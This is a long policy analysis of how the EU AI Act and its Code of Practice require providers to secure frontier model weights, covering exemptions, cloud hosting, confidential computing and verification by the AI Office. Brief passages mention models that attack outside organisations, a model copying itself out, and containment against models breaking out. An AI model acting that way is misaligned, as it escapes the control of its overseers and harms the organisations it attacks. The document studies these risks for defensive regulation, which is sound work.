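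Others argue that the exemption applies only inside the test environment. MLex notes that it does not cover real-world testing, although it is unclear how this applies to a model that ends up in the real world by accident. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating outside the test environment. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that some lawyers take the opposing view, that the exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach.

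The dispute matters less for theft if the provider eventually releases the model. Suppose someone copies the example model's weights in January 2026 and the provider releases the model on 2 March. Security measures adopted on the release date cannot undo the theft. Even on the narrow reading, the AI Office could reasonably ask how the provider protected the weights before release, because that protection determines whether they are still secret. A fine for the January lapse alone would be much harder to defend, because the provider could argue that Article 55 did not yet apply to it.

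The dispute matters most for models that a company never releases. These may be its most capable models, and on the narrow reading the Act does not require the company to protect them. A signatory of the Code has promised to protect its models before release as well as after, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. Breaking that promise would weaken the signatory's claim to be following the Code, but would not necessarily infringe the Act.

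### When an open-weight release ends the duty

The best open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by some months, so the Code's exemption can take effect while customers are still using a closed model. Suppose another company publishes the weights of a clearly stronger model on 2 November 2026, eight months after the release of the example model. From that day, the provider no longer has to follow the Code's security commitment for the example model. If the provider released a successor in August that is still better than any open-weight model, the commitment continues to apply in full to the successor.

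The commitment lasted at most 400 days from the day the example model crossed the threshold. Its length depends heavily on the gap between open and closed models. With a gap of four months, it would have ended on 2 July 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone, and with a gap of a year, it would last until March 2027.

The exemption is consistent with reading "adequate" as appropriate to the risk, and money now spent on guarding the old weights could instead go to protecting the new ones. But Article 55 contains no such exemption, so a signatory that relies on the one in the Code may still have to justify doing so under the Act.

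The exemption creates two practical problems. First, it removes the whole security commitment, including protection against sabotage. If ten million people still use the older model, an intruder who secretly alters its weights could harm them, however good the open alternative is. Second, the older model often shares servers, administrators and passwords with its successor, so relaxing security for one may give intruders a way into the other.

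The exemption refers to weights that are "publicly available for download" and does not require the developer to have published them. If thieves stole one company's best model and posted it online, every company with a weaker model could claim the exemption. This is logical, since the dangerous abilities would then be available to everyone, but it means one provider's security failure can reduce the protection that others must provide.

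### Weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous field

The Code exempts a model whose "capabilities are inferior" to those of an open-weight model, but does not specify which capabilities count. Suppose the open model from November is better at mathematics, programming and languages, but solves only 35% of a set of hard laboratory problems in virology, while the older closed model solves 60%. This is quite possible, because the developer of an open model may deliberately remove dangerous biology from its training data.

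If the models are compared by overall score, the closed model is inferior and therefore exempt. A criminal group could then steal the ability that the open model lacks from a poorly guarded server, so the exemption would remove protection where it matters most.

A provider could defend the overall reading by pointing to Appendix 2.2 of the Code, which allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must make this comparison separately for each systemic risk and leave a wide enough margin for error. The model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of both general abilities and abilities specific to that risk, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. The provider might argue that the drafters could have required a similarly detailed comparison for the security exemption and chose not to.

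The better reading is that the closed model must be inferior in every field relevant to a systemic risk. The Code requires its commitments to be interpreted in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. This commitment is meant to keep the risks from theft acceptable, and a model that leads in virology creates a risk that the open model does not. The plural "capabilities" also supports this reading. Because the text compares the closed model with a single open-weight model, a provider should not be able to rely on one open model that is better at programming and another that is better at biology. A thief may want both abilities in one model.

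The drafters could settle the matter by applying the test in Appendix 2.2 to the security exemption. They could also require providers to notify the AI Office when they use it. A provider that relies on Appendix 2.2 must justify this in its Model Report, but the Code has no equivalent rule for the security exemption. Without one, the AI Office might not learn that a provider had stopped protecting a model until something went wrong.

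### Publication, retirement and deletion

When a provider publishes its own weights, nobody can steal that version any more, and the Code's security commitment ends for it. Versions that stay secret, such as one without safety training, still need protection. The Act's own duty also continues after publication. An intruder who replaced the official download with a sabotaged copy could reach everyone who trusts the source. The Code's commitment no longer covers this risk, so a careful provider would publish a cryptographic fingerprint with the weights and secure the download page.

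Retiring a model without deleting it ends the Code's duty to monitor how it behaves on the market, but not the duty to protect its weights. Retired models are easy to neglect because the engineers who knew where the copies were have moved to other projects. In many cases, the release of a stronger open-weight model will already have ended the duty to protect the weights. The retired models that still need protection will be those with an unusual dangerous ability, so neglecting them carries the most risk.

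The Code does not define secure deletion. Ordinary deletion usually removes only a file's entry in the drive's index, and the model's weights stay on the drive until they are overwritten. Physically destroying the drive is more reliable but expensive. If the provider has encrypted every copy, it can instead destroy the keys, which makes all the copies unreadable at once, including any backup that nobody can find. This fails if anyone has kept a spare key or an unencrypted copy. The provider would do best to work through its registry and record what happened to each copy, because the model has not been deleted if even one copy is unaccounted for.

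Fine-tuned copies need the same protection as the original model. Fine-tuning adapts a model with a small amount of further training, so the copy keeps nearly everything that made the original valuable. When the provider does the fine-tuning, the Commission's guidelines treat the new version as part of the same model's life cycle. A customer who fine-tunes a model normally takes on no duties, because the general FAQ treats them as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the example model, that threshold is about 5 trillion tokens. A company adapting the model to its own documents might use 10 billion, which is 500 times fewer.

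The original provider therefore remains responsible for protecting the customer's version, at least where that version runs on the provider's servers. If a customer has a copy on its own machines, the provider needs a contract requiring the customer to protect the copy and eventually delete it. Before claiming the exemption, the provider must also compare each version separately with the best open model, because a copy fine-tuned on virology may be stronger than that model even when the general model is weaker. Deleting the general model does not end the duty to protect the fine-tuned copy.

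## Securing data centres and clouds the provider does not own

Many copies that a provider has to track until deletion are on machines it does not own. According to the European Parliament briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), large models are likely to need cloud computing, because a company that avoids it must build and maintain its own infrastructure at high cost. Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models. For example, Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's Claude models, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's.

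Article 55 binds only the model's provider, even when another company owns the servers and employs the guards. The provider must therefore ensure the protection of infrastructure it may not be allowed to enter.

### Who controls which layer

A provider can own its data centre, lease space in someone else's building and install its own servers there, or rent both the space and the servers from a cloud company. The table lists who can secure each layer. Its last column refers to attestation, a signed report that a chip produces about its own state.

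| Layer | Own data centre | Leased space | Rented cloud servers | How a provider can check a rented layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider | Landlord | Cloud company or its landlord | Inspections, certificates |
| Hardware | Provider | Provider | Cloud company | Attestation identifies genuine chips, but not devices that someone has added |
| Firmware (software built into hardware) | Chip maker writes it, provider updates it | Chip maker writes it, provider updates it | Chip maker writes it, cloud company updates it | Attestation reports the version |
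| Virtual machines | Provider | Provider | Cloud company runs the host, provider runs the machine inside it | Attestation identifies the software that started |
| Encryption keys | Provider | Provider | Whoever runs the key service | The provider's own logs, if it runs the service |
| Software that runs the model | Provider | Provider | Provider, or a partner that serves the model | Code review, attestation |
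| Staff with access | Provider's | Provider's, plus the landlord's in the building | Provider's and cloud company's | Contract terms, audit reports |

A model provider gives outsiders less access when it leases data centre space than when it rents cloud servers. A landlord's technician can physically reach the machines but has no login to them. A cloud company's administrators control the host software, which divides each physical server into virtual machines for different customers. On an ordinary server, that software can read a customer's memory, including any model weights in it.

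The provider has the least control when a partner serves the model to the partner's own customers. The partner may then also run the software and hold the keys, and the provider can verify very little unless the contract allows it.

### What contracts and certificates can do

A provider that rents has to rely mainly on its contract for the security of the building and its staff. A useful contract names every site where the weights may be stored, restricts who may touch the machines, lets the provider or its auditor inspect them, and sets a short deadline for reporting a break-in. It also extends these terms to the operator's subcontractors.

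How much an inspection right protects the provider depends on how often the provider uses it. Suppose a bribed technician attaches a device to a server and removes it after 30 days. A single visit at a random time of year has about an 8% chance of falling within that period, while a provider that visits every 30 days would almost certainly visit during it. The Code requires "regular" inspections for unauthorised devices but sets no interval.

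A breach notice from the operator comes too late to prevent a theft, but it lets the provider replace its keys and check its other sites. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious breach to the AI Office starts only when the provider learns that its model was involved, so an operator that waits a month to tell the provider also delays that report by a month.

Certificates and assurance reports cover the operator's own layers. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate helps only if its scope includes the building the provider relies on. Cloud companies commonly offer SOC 2 reports, which describe the operator's controls and the results of an auditor's tests, often covering several months. These reports contain more evidence than a certificate, but they usually list controls that the customer must operate, and they can exclude the operator's suppliers. A provider with a clean report on its cloud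 company may therefore have no evidence about the landlord responsible for the building's physical security.

Some requirements have to be settled before a data centre is built. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard, which is meant to stop the strongest state attackers, allows only the most strictly vetted staff to enter the protected zone without an escort. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and vendors must be escorted continuously. A tenant could hardly impose these rules on a shared building where the landlord's technicians come and go. In an earlier talk, *Security* (2025), Thiergart argued that SL5, unlike the lower levels, would require AI developers, large cloud companies and the government to work together.

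### How confidential computing keeps the operator out

Confidential computing protects a running model's weights by keeping them in a part of the hardware that the host software cannot read. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, the customer must still trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and keys, but not the cloud company's administrators.

Suppose a provider wants to run its model on a rented server without giving the cloud company access to the weights. It could do so in six steps:

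1. It uploads the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a service that it runs elsewhere.
2. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine, and the processor takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software as it loads.
3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that the chip maker vouches for. The AI chip produces a similar report about itself.
4. The provider's key service checks the signatures, the firmware versions and the fingerprint against a list of what the provider has approved.
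5. If everything matches, the service sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine.
6. The machine decrypts the weights into protected memory and starts answering requests.

An administrator who copies the stored file cannot use it without the key. If the administrator adds a program that sends the weights out, the fingerprint changes and the service does not release the key. The service also logs every machine that receives a key, and the provider can compare this log with its registry of copies.

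Confidential computing may also reduce the number of people the provider has to vet, because far fewer of the cloud company's administrators could reach the weights. Zacherl's copy of the Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who "might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased weights. On an ordinary rented server, that arguably includes the cloud company's administrators, whom the provider cannot easily check.

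Confidential computing is available on rented AI chips. For instance, Google Cloud supports confidential virtual machines with Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

### What it costs

How much confidential computing reduces performance depends heavily on how well the operator configures the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with this protection on and off. With it on, a well-configured system processed about 1% to 3% less when answering requests. With standard software, the loss could reach 30% to 40%, mainly because every instruction to the AI chip must cross an encrypted channel. Training performance on all eight chips fell by 10% to 13%, because the chips exchange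 large amounts of encrypted data.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reported speed losses of 13% to 27% on the newer B300. The chip's calculations ran at 99.8% of normal speed, and nearly all the loss came from moving data between the processor and the AI chip. Much of this loss was avoidable. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test, and a redesigned loading program cut the time to load a large model from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds.

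The lower figures seem the better guide to what a careful provider can achieve, since both teams traced most of the loss to fixable software problems. Asad and Grunseid also repeated their main measurements five times, while most of Yin and Wang's results come from single runs. Both teams work for confidential computing companies, so independent tests would still be useful.

A provider that needs 500 servers to answer its customers would need about ten more at a loss of 2% and about 185 more at 27%. At 2%, it could hardly argue that confidential computing is too expensive to be "appropriate" under the Code. It could still make that argument for training, because Asad and Grunseid measured eight chips in one server and did not test transfers between servers, whereas a large training run uses thousands of chips in many servers.

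### What attestation cannot prove

Attestation shows which software started, but not whether that software is safe. If the provider approves a program with a flaw that leaks weights, the key service will release the key to that program. Thiergart and colleagues raise the related problem that an attacker might combine several individually authorised operations to get data out. Current commercial chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

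The evidence also does not cover some of the cloud company's equipment. Yin and Wang found that a customer renting several linked B300 chips cannot verify the software that controls the links between them or the routes it has set up. The cloud company still runs that software, so the customer has to trust it.

Physical access is the most serious limit. In 2025, researchers showed that someone who can attach a device to a running server's memory can extract secrets that confidential computing is meant to protect. On some processors, the attacker can then forge attestation reports. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope for its protection, and AMD takes the same position.

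A forged report could lead the provider's key service to send the key to a machine in the attacker's workshop. Standard attestation does not reveal this, because it identifies the chip and its software but not who manages the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that a server's operator sign a certificate for its processor's unique identity. The key service would then refuse any machine without a certificate from the expected operator. In tests, the extra check took only a few milliseconds. Intel and AMD have comparable schemes for their own processors.

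This remedy depends on the operator's physical security, as Sakurai acknowledges. It excludes a machine in a stranger's workshop but not a certified server that the operator's own technician has tampered with. Confidential computing therefore protects strongly against remote intruders and administrators, but much less against people who can open the server. A provider that uses it still needs guards, vetted technicians and frequent inspections, and on rented premises the provider depends on the operator for most of these.

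### What EU law asks of operators

Cloud and data-centre companies have their own security duties under NIS2, whose open standard resembles Article 55's. Recital 31 of the directive calls for these duties to cover physical security comprehensively. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets more detailed requirements, based partly on ISO/IEC 27001. Operators must address theft, sabotage, insider threats and unauthorised physical access. They should also include security clauses in their supplier contracts. Background checks on staff may cover criminal records and past employment.

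This fills part of the gap that the provider's contract leaves, because a cloud company should pass security requirements on to its landlord. But under the annex to the implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, operators set their risk tolerance according to their own "risk appetite". They must also weigh a measure's cost against its expected benefit. An operator may have thousands of customers and not know that one of them stores a model with dangerous abilities, so it could reasonably choose security that suits the others but is too weak for that one.

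The rules on reporting incidents are more specific. A cloud company must report any suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of customers' data, however few customers it affects. A data-centre company must report any compromise of physical access to its building, even if nothing was stolen. Operators must also report the theft of trade secrets, but only their own, so the theft of a customer's model weights does not qualify under that rule.

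These reports go to national authorities, not to the AI Office. NIS2 also requires operators, where appropriate, to tell customers about significant incidents that are likely to disrupt their service. Copying weights does not disrupt the service, so an operator might report a theft to its national authority without being clearly required by NIS2 to tell the provider. The contract should require notice of any suspected unauthorised access to the provider's machines, whether or not the service is affected.

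NIS2 also treats owned and rented buildings differently. Under recital 35, an in-house data centre that a company runs for its own purposes is not a "data centre service", so the rules for data-centre companies no longer apply when a provider moves from a leased building to its own. NIS2 may still cover the provider as a cloud computing company, because it counts software sold as an online service as cloud computing, and this arguably includes access to a model over the internet.

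### The missing cloud certificate

A European certificate for cloud services could help providers assess the security of their operators. ENISA has been drafting one (EUCS) under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which defines three assurance levels partly by the attackers each is meant to address. The "high" level aims to minimise the risk of state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, while "substantial" assumes attackers with limited skills and resources. These levels are much less precise than RAND's scale, but an EUCS certificate would give the AI Office some indication of which attackers the operator had prepared for.

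The EU has not adopted the scheme. Its approval was on the agenda for a meeting of national experts in June 2024, but the item was withdrawn, according to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*. Member states disagreed about sovereignty, meaning whether a certificate should also require protection from foreign governments' control. The final draft was still pending in February 2026, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package* says work is "expected to resume" but gives no date.

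In January 2026, the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would limit certification schemes to technical risks. This might end the dispute over sovereignty requirements by moving them elsewhere. Certificates would remain voluntary unless another law required them, and Article 55 of the AI Act does not require them.

Even a "high" certificate would leave much of the provider's duty uncovered. It would provide evidence about the building, the host software and the operator's staff, but not about who holds the keys or whether the provider has approved a flawed program. It also would not show that the operator can protect an asset as valuable as a leading model.

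### Whether the operator's compliance is enough

A provider might argue that it has done its duty by choosing an operator that complies with NIS2 and holds every relevant certificate. This argument has some merit, because large cloud companies often have bigger security teams than their customers, and a provider cannot be expected to run another company's data centre. Making the provider responsible for every failure there could lead it to use its own, less secure data centre instead.

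Article 55 requires the provider to "ensure" the protection of the model's infrastructure, whoever owns it. Commitment 6 of the Code is slightly less clear, since it covers signatories' "models and their physical infrastructure", which a signatory could read as excluding a rented building. That reading fits badly with Appendix 4, which requires signatories to restrict entry to data centres and keep a registry of "all devices and locations" that store weights, regardless of who owns them. The Code also lists "lack of appropriate infrastructure security" among the possible sources of systemic risk that providers must consider.

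The more convincing view is that a provider remains responsible for security work it delegates. The NIS2 implementing regulation similarly lets companies assign security roles to outside parties while keeping their own duties. The provider can then use the operator's compliance as evidence, but the weight of that evidence depends on whether the operator prepared for the attackers in the provider's Security Goal.

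Suppose the provider's security goal covers insiders, and a bribed technician at the cloud company tampers with a server and copies the weights. The provider would have a good case that its protection was adequate if it had checked the site's certificates, kept the keys in its own service, required two people for any work on its servers and inspected them every month. If one technician could work on the servers alone and the provider had never asked about this, it would have missed its own goal, even if the cloud company fully complied with NIS2. The provider might also be negligent, which is one of the conditions for a fine.

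One practical reason for keeping the duty with the provider is that it decides where to put the weights and knows what the model can do, whereas a cloud company may not even know that it is hosting the model. If no operator will accept terms that suit a very dangerous model, the provider can keep that model on its own premises.

### When the servers are outside the EU

Article 55 requires a provider that sells access to its model in the EU to protect the weights wherever they are. NIS2 applies more narrowly. Operators established in the EU fall under the jurisdiction of the member state where they have their main establishment, according to *Article 26 Jurisdiction and territoriality*, and those based elsewhere must appoint a representative if they offer services in the EU, under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022). A data centre owner in Texas that offers nothing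 in the EU falls outside the directive. If a provider trains its model there, no European authority supervises the building, and the provider has to obtain by contract the protections NIS2 would have required. The proposed Cybersecurity Act would not change this, because it follows the same rules on location, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed, including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

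Location also affects which governments can obtain the weights. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can order American cloud companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in Europe. In June 2026, the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of sovereignty for cloud services used in sensitive government work. US companies cannot meet them because of the CLOUD Act, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026). The levels apply to what governments buy, so they would not by themselves restrict where a provider keeps its model.

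Keeping the encryption keys from the cloud company offers some protection, because the company can then hand over only encrypted files. This does not help if the authorities send the order to the provider itself. It is also unclear whether access under a foreign court order counts as "unauthorised" under recital 115, since the order is lawful where it was issued.

A government can also send people into a data centre on its territory, and confidential computing is weakest against physical access. A provider whose Security Goal includes state attackers should therefore treat the choice of country as a security decision. It might choose not to host its most dangerous model in some countries, even if customers there get slower responses.

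## Proving security to the AI Office without exposing it

A provider that has secured its own servers and the ones it rents still has to convince the AI Office that the protection is adequate. To judge this, the Office needs to know which attackers the provider prepared for, which controls it uses and how they performed in tests. The same information would help someone trying to steal the model, because a complete list of controls also shows which ones are missing.

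### Detail for judging security and detail for breaking it

The conflict is smaller than it first seems, because an official and a thief mostly need different levels of detail. A provider could describe how it protects its encryption keys in three ways:

- "We encrypt all weights and manage the keys securely."
- "Tamper-resistant machines hold the keys. Two of six administrators must approve any export, and an outside team failed to get around this rule in May."
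- The second description, plus the six administrators' names, the machines' network addresses and the version of their software.

The first description is too vague to assess. The second lets an official judge whether one bribed employee could export the weights. The names, addresses and software version add little to that judgement, but a thief could use them to find six people to bribe and to search the software for flaws. It would make sense for the Office to ask for the second description in writing and look at the rest only on the provider's premises.

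Unrepaired weaknesses are harder to handle. If one test server lacks the two-person rule and the repair will take three months, the Office needs to know, but the same information would help a thief.

### What signatories hand over

Signatories of the Code describe their security in the Model Report. According to Zacherl's copy of the text, the report must contain:

- the Security Goal
- all the security measures the provider has implemented
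- how these measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's
- a justification for each replacement of a control listed in Appendix 4
- any new or substantially changed measures planned for the models of the next six months

The explanation of how the measures meet the goal is the most useful part. A provider that names criminal groups and insiders as its attackers has to argue that its controls would stop them, and an official can compare the argument with RAND's SL3 measures. But the provider assesses its own alignment and does not have to reach any particular level.

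The Code also requires less proof of security than of model testing. For dangerous capabilities, signatories must supply all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. For security, they supply descriptions and must attach available reports from external parties, which should include any independent security review, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The Code does not clearly require them to attach results from penetration tests run by their own staff.

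Signatories must send the Office an unredacted report, unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. They therefore cannot redact a passage because it is commercially sensitive or because a leak would be dangerous. However, the Code does not specify how detailed the descriptions must be, so a cautious signatory could send an unredacted report with very little detail.

The report is due by the time the model reaches the market, but a signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer. It must send an interim report at once, but this need not include the security account, so the example model that went on sale on 2 March 2026 could have been available for three weeks before the Office read how its provider protected it. During the earlier months of training and internal use, the Office may have the provider's safety and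 security framework, but this sets out planned measures and is weak evidence of what the provider has built.

A signatory must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, even if attackers' tools have improved. It must still update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, for instance after a near miss.

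The public learns much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken security or disclose sensitive commercial information. The summary need only describe the security measures at a high level. This is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell a strong report from a vague one and have to rely on the Office.

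### Reporting a breach

The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach applies whether a person steals the weights or a model copies itself out. A signatory that learns of a theft on 1 June must send its first report by 6 June, covering the dates, the harm, the chain of events and its response. It must then update the Office at least every four weeks. If it resolves the incident on 10 August, the final report is due by 9 October and must include an analysis of the root cause. The signatory must keep the records for at least five years.

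Under the Code's glossary, a theft of model weights can count as resolved while the thief still has the model. An incident is resolved once the signatory has corrected the harm "if possible" and taken measures to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

The first report may also describe a vulnerability that the provider has not yet fixed. The Office should probably restrict access to these reports more tightly than to anything else it receives.

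### What providers outside the Code must show

Providers that have not signed the Code do not have to submit a Model Report to the Office. They must still report serious incidents without undue delay and demonstrate that their own means of compliance are adequate. The Act also requires all systemic-risk providers to keep technical documentation that covers testing and system architecture, but its list of required contents does not mention security controls.

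The Commission's guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's, and warn that these providers may receive more requests for information. A non-signatory would do well to write something close to the security part of a Model Report in advance, because it may otherwise have to assemble one by a deadline the Office sets.

### What the Office can demand

If informal dialogue fails, Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that refusing access to a model can lead to a fine. Before ordering changes under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

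The Act's scientific panel can also start the process by sending the Commission an alert, which requires a simple majority. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that such an alert allows the Commission to use these powers.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission request access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system while using it. It can demand every level of access that the provider's employees have, and more. The provider may not impose restrictions that would substantially hinder a proper evaluation.

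Such access could itself weaken security. The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's access to the model where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This is understandable, because a provider that could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them. But an intruder using an evaluator's stolen login while logging is off would leave fewer traces. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping the logs itself and leaving the limits on outgoing data in place, since these limits do not reveal which questions the evaluators ask.

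The rules on access do not mention entering buildings, so it is unclear whether "infrastructure" covers a physical inspection or only a connection to the servers. A cloud company may also own the building, while the Commission addresses its decision to the model's provider. A provider that rents from a cloud company should therefore make sure its contract allows official visits.

### The first requests for information

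The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The best source for the date is *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. The date is consistent with Euractiv's 26 August report, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

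Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, and how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The requests also covered outside evaluators' access and the monitoring of models after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen later cited another example of a security question, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Office therefore seems to treat containment as part of security, as the Code does.

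It is less clear who received the requests. Cornelißen counts more than 30 providers, but Euractiv links that number to separate questions about copyright. Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have received no request in August. The recipients' replies do not appear to be public.

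Both companies received requests in October about the incidents in which their models had attacked outside organisations. They had already volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the companies had replied and the Commission was assessing their answers. Bloomberg's sources expected that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The sources described a possible failure to assess risk during internal research, so the first case may reveal little about what counts as adequate protection against theft.

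If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can send another, after which the provider risks a fine for not answering. A provider is more likely to answer with too little detail than not to answer at all, and recognizing an inadequate answer takes expertise.

The Office had 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July, Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Not all of them are security specialists, although ENISA provides support. If ten providers each sent two reports a year, and each report took five people four weeks to check, the work would occupy about nine people full time, or a quarter of the evaluation unit, not counting incident investigations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that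 at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What each kind of evidence proves and reveals

The AI Office has to choose its evidence carefully because it has so few staff. The table compares five ways a provider could show that no employee acting alone can export model weights.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | How the provider designed the rule | The whole design, in a form that is easy to copy | Staff may not follow the design |
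| Inspection on site | How the systems worked when officials saw them | Little, if officials take no copies away | The provider can prepare for the visit |
| Independent auditor's opinion | That a specialist checked the rule and found it working | Only the conclusion to the Office, but the details to the auditor | Depends on the auditor's skill and independence |
| Red-team results | Whether one team could get around the rule | Any route that worked | A failed attack proves much less than a successful one |
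| Automated attestation | Which software started on each machine it covers | Software fingerprints and the number of machines | Cannot detect a flaw in approved software, or two administrators working together |

A few failed red-team attacks are weak evidence of security. If three independent teams each had a 63% chance of stealing a decoy file, all three would still fail about 5% of the time. Ten teams would all fail about as often if each had a 26% chance. No provider will commission ten exercises at a million euros each, so the Office should also ask how far each team got and what stopped it.

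Attestation reveals the least to the Office. An auditor could review the software that controls exports and give the Office its cryptographic fingerprint. The provider's machines would then send signed reports every day, and the Office would only need to check that the fingerprints matched, without ever holding the code. But a server that the provider had left out would send no report, so someone would still have to look for such machines.

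A similar technique could protect the registry of weight copies, which would help thieves find them. Each month, the provider would add a long random number to the registry and send the Office only a fingerprint of the result. Nobody could work out the locations from the fingerprint. If officials later visited and asked for the March registry, they could check it against the March fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it since. A match would not prove that the registry was accurate in the first place, so officials would also have to compare some of its entries with the actual machines.

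The most practical combination is probably a moderately detailed written explanation, an on-site inspection of sensitive records, and a red-team exercise scaled to the attackers described in the Security Goal. The Office would then hold fairly little that a thief could use.

### How other regulators verify security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), examined seven US security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a successful regime needs a capable lead organisation, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. The EU has strong enforcement powers over AI providers, but its security requirement is vague and it has little capacity to verify compliance.

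The three industries handle secrecy differently. The US nuclear regulator defines the attacker that a power plant must withstand, publishes a general description and restricts the details to people who need them. It tests each plant's guards with a mock attack at least once every three years. The US chemical security programme, whose legal authority lapsed in July 2023, collected companies' security plans, sent inspectors to check them and created a category of protected information for the files. Health-care regulation relies more on complaints and breach reports, and the government makes the larger breaches public.

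The nuclear approach fits model weights best. Breach reports help hospitals improve, but they come too late for weights that someone has already copied. A partly secret description of the attacker would also let the EU tell providers what to prepare for without revealing providers' exact weaknesses to attackers. However, the nuclear regulator has far more staff than the AI Office, and power plants change much more slowly than AI companies.

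Mitch and colleagues also sketch possible regimes for AI. The strictest combines in-person inspections, government penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts), quarterly risk reports and whistleblower protection. Two lighter versions rely on regular vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside assessors. Mitch and colleagues expect the strictest regime to provide the most security and cost industry the most.

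The AI Office already has a tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. This could help with security, because an employee may know that 15 people share a password even though the Model Report describes individual accounts. Government penetration tests would add more. The testers would not depend on the provider for payment, and the results could stay within government, but the EU would need to recruit or borrow people skilled enough that their failure to break in would be evidence of good security.

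### Who audits the auditors

An auditor whom a provider hires has a reason to be lenient, because the provider can choose a different one next year. The rules for experts whom the European Commission appoints are better. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, staff or funding with a model provider, and any contract between them in at least the previous 12 months. Each expert declares their interests. A provider can submit a reasoned objection to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

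The people best able to break into an AI company have often worked for one recently, so skill and independence can conflict. The rules require the Commission to take such contracts into account, which leaves it some room to appoint a specialist with past ties to a different provider. That may sometimes be better than appointing an independent expert who would miss a security weakness.

The Code also requires signatories to make someone responsible for internal assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for assigning this and other risk responsibilities. An internal auditor knows the systems well and exposes nothing to outsiders, but works for the company under review.

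The Office could repeat a random sample of the audits done by auditors that providers hire. If it repeated one audit in five, an auditor who carried out ten careless audits would have about an 89% chance of having at least one repeated. Auditors would have to know that a serious failure could end their role in the scheme. The Office would need only a fraction of the staff required to do every audit itself.

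### The Office's files as a target

The AI Office will hold security descriptions from most of the leading providers, so one successful attack could expose all of them. In December 2020, another EU regulator, the European Medicines Agency, disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders had accessed documents on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. Some of the documents later appeared online.

Even a well-defended second copy of a provider's security report adds risk. If the provider and the Office each had a hypothetical 2% chance per year of having their copy stolen, the provider's overall risk would roughly double to 4%. The added risk would be negligible only if the Office were much more secure than the providers.

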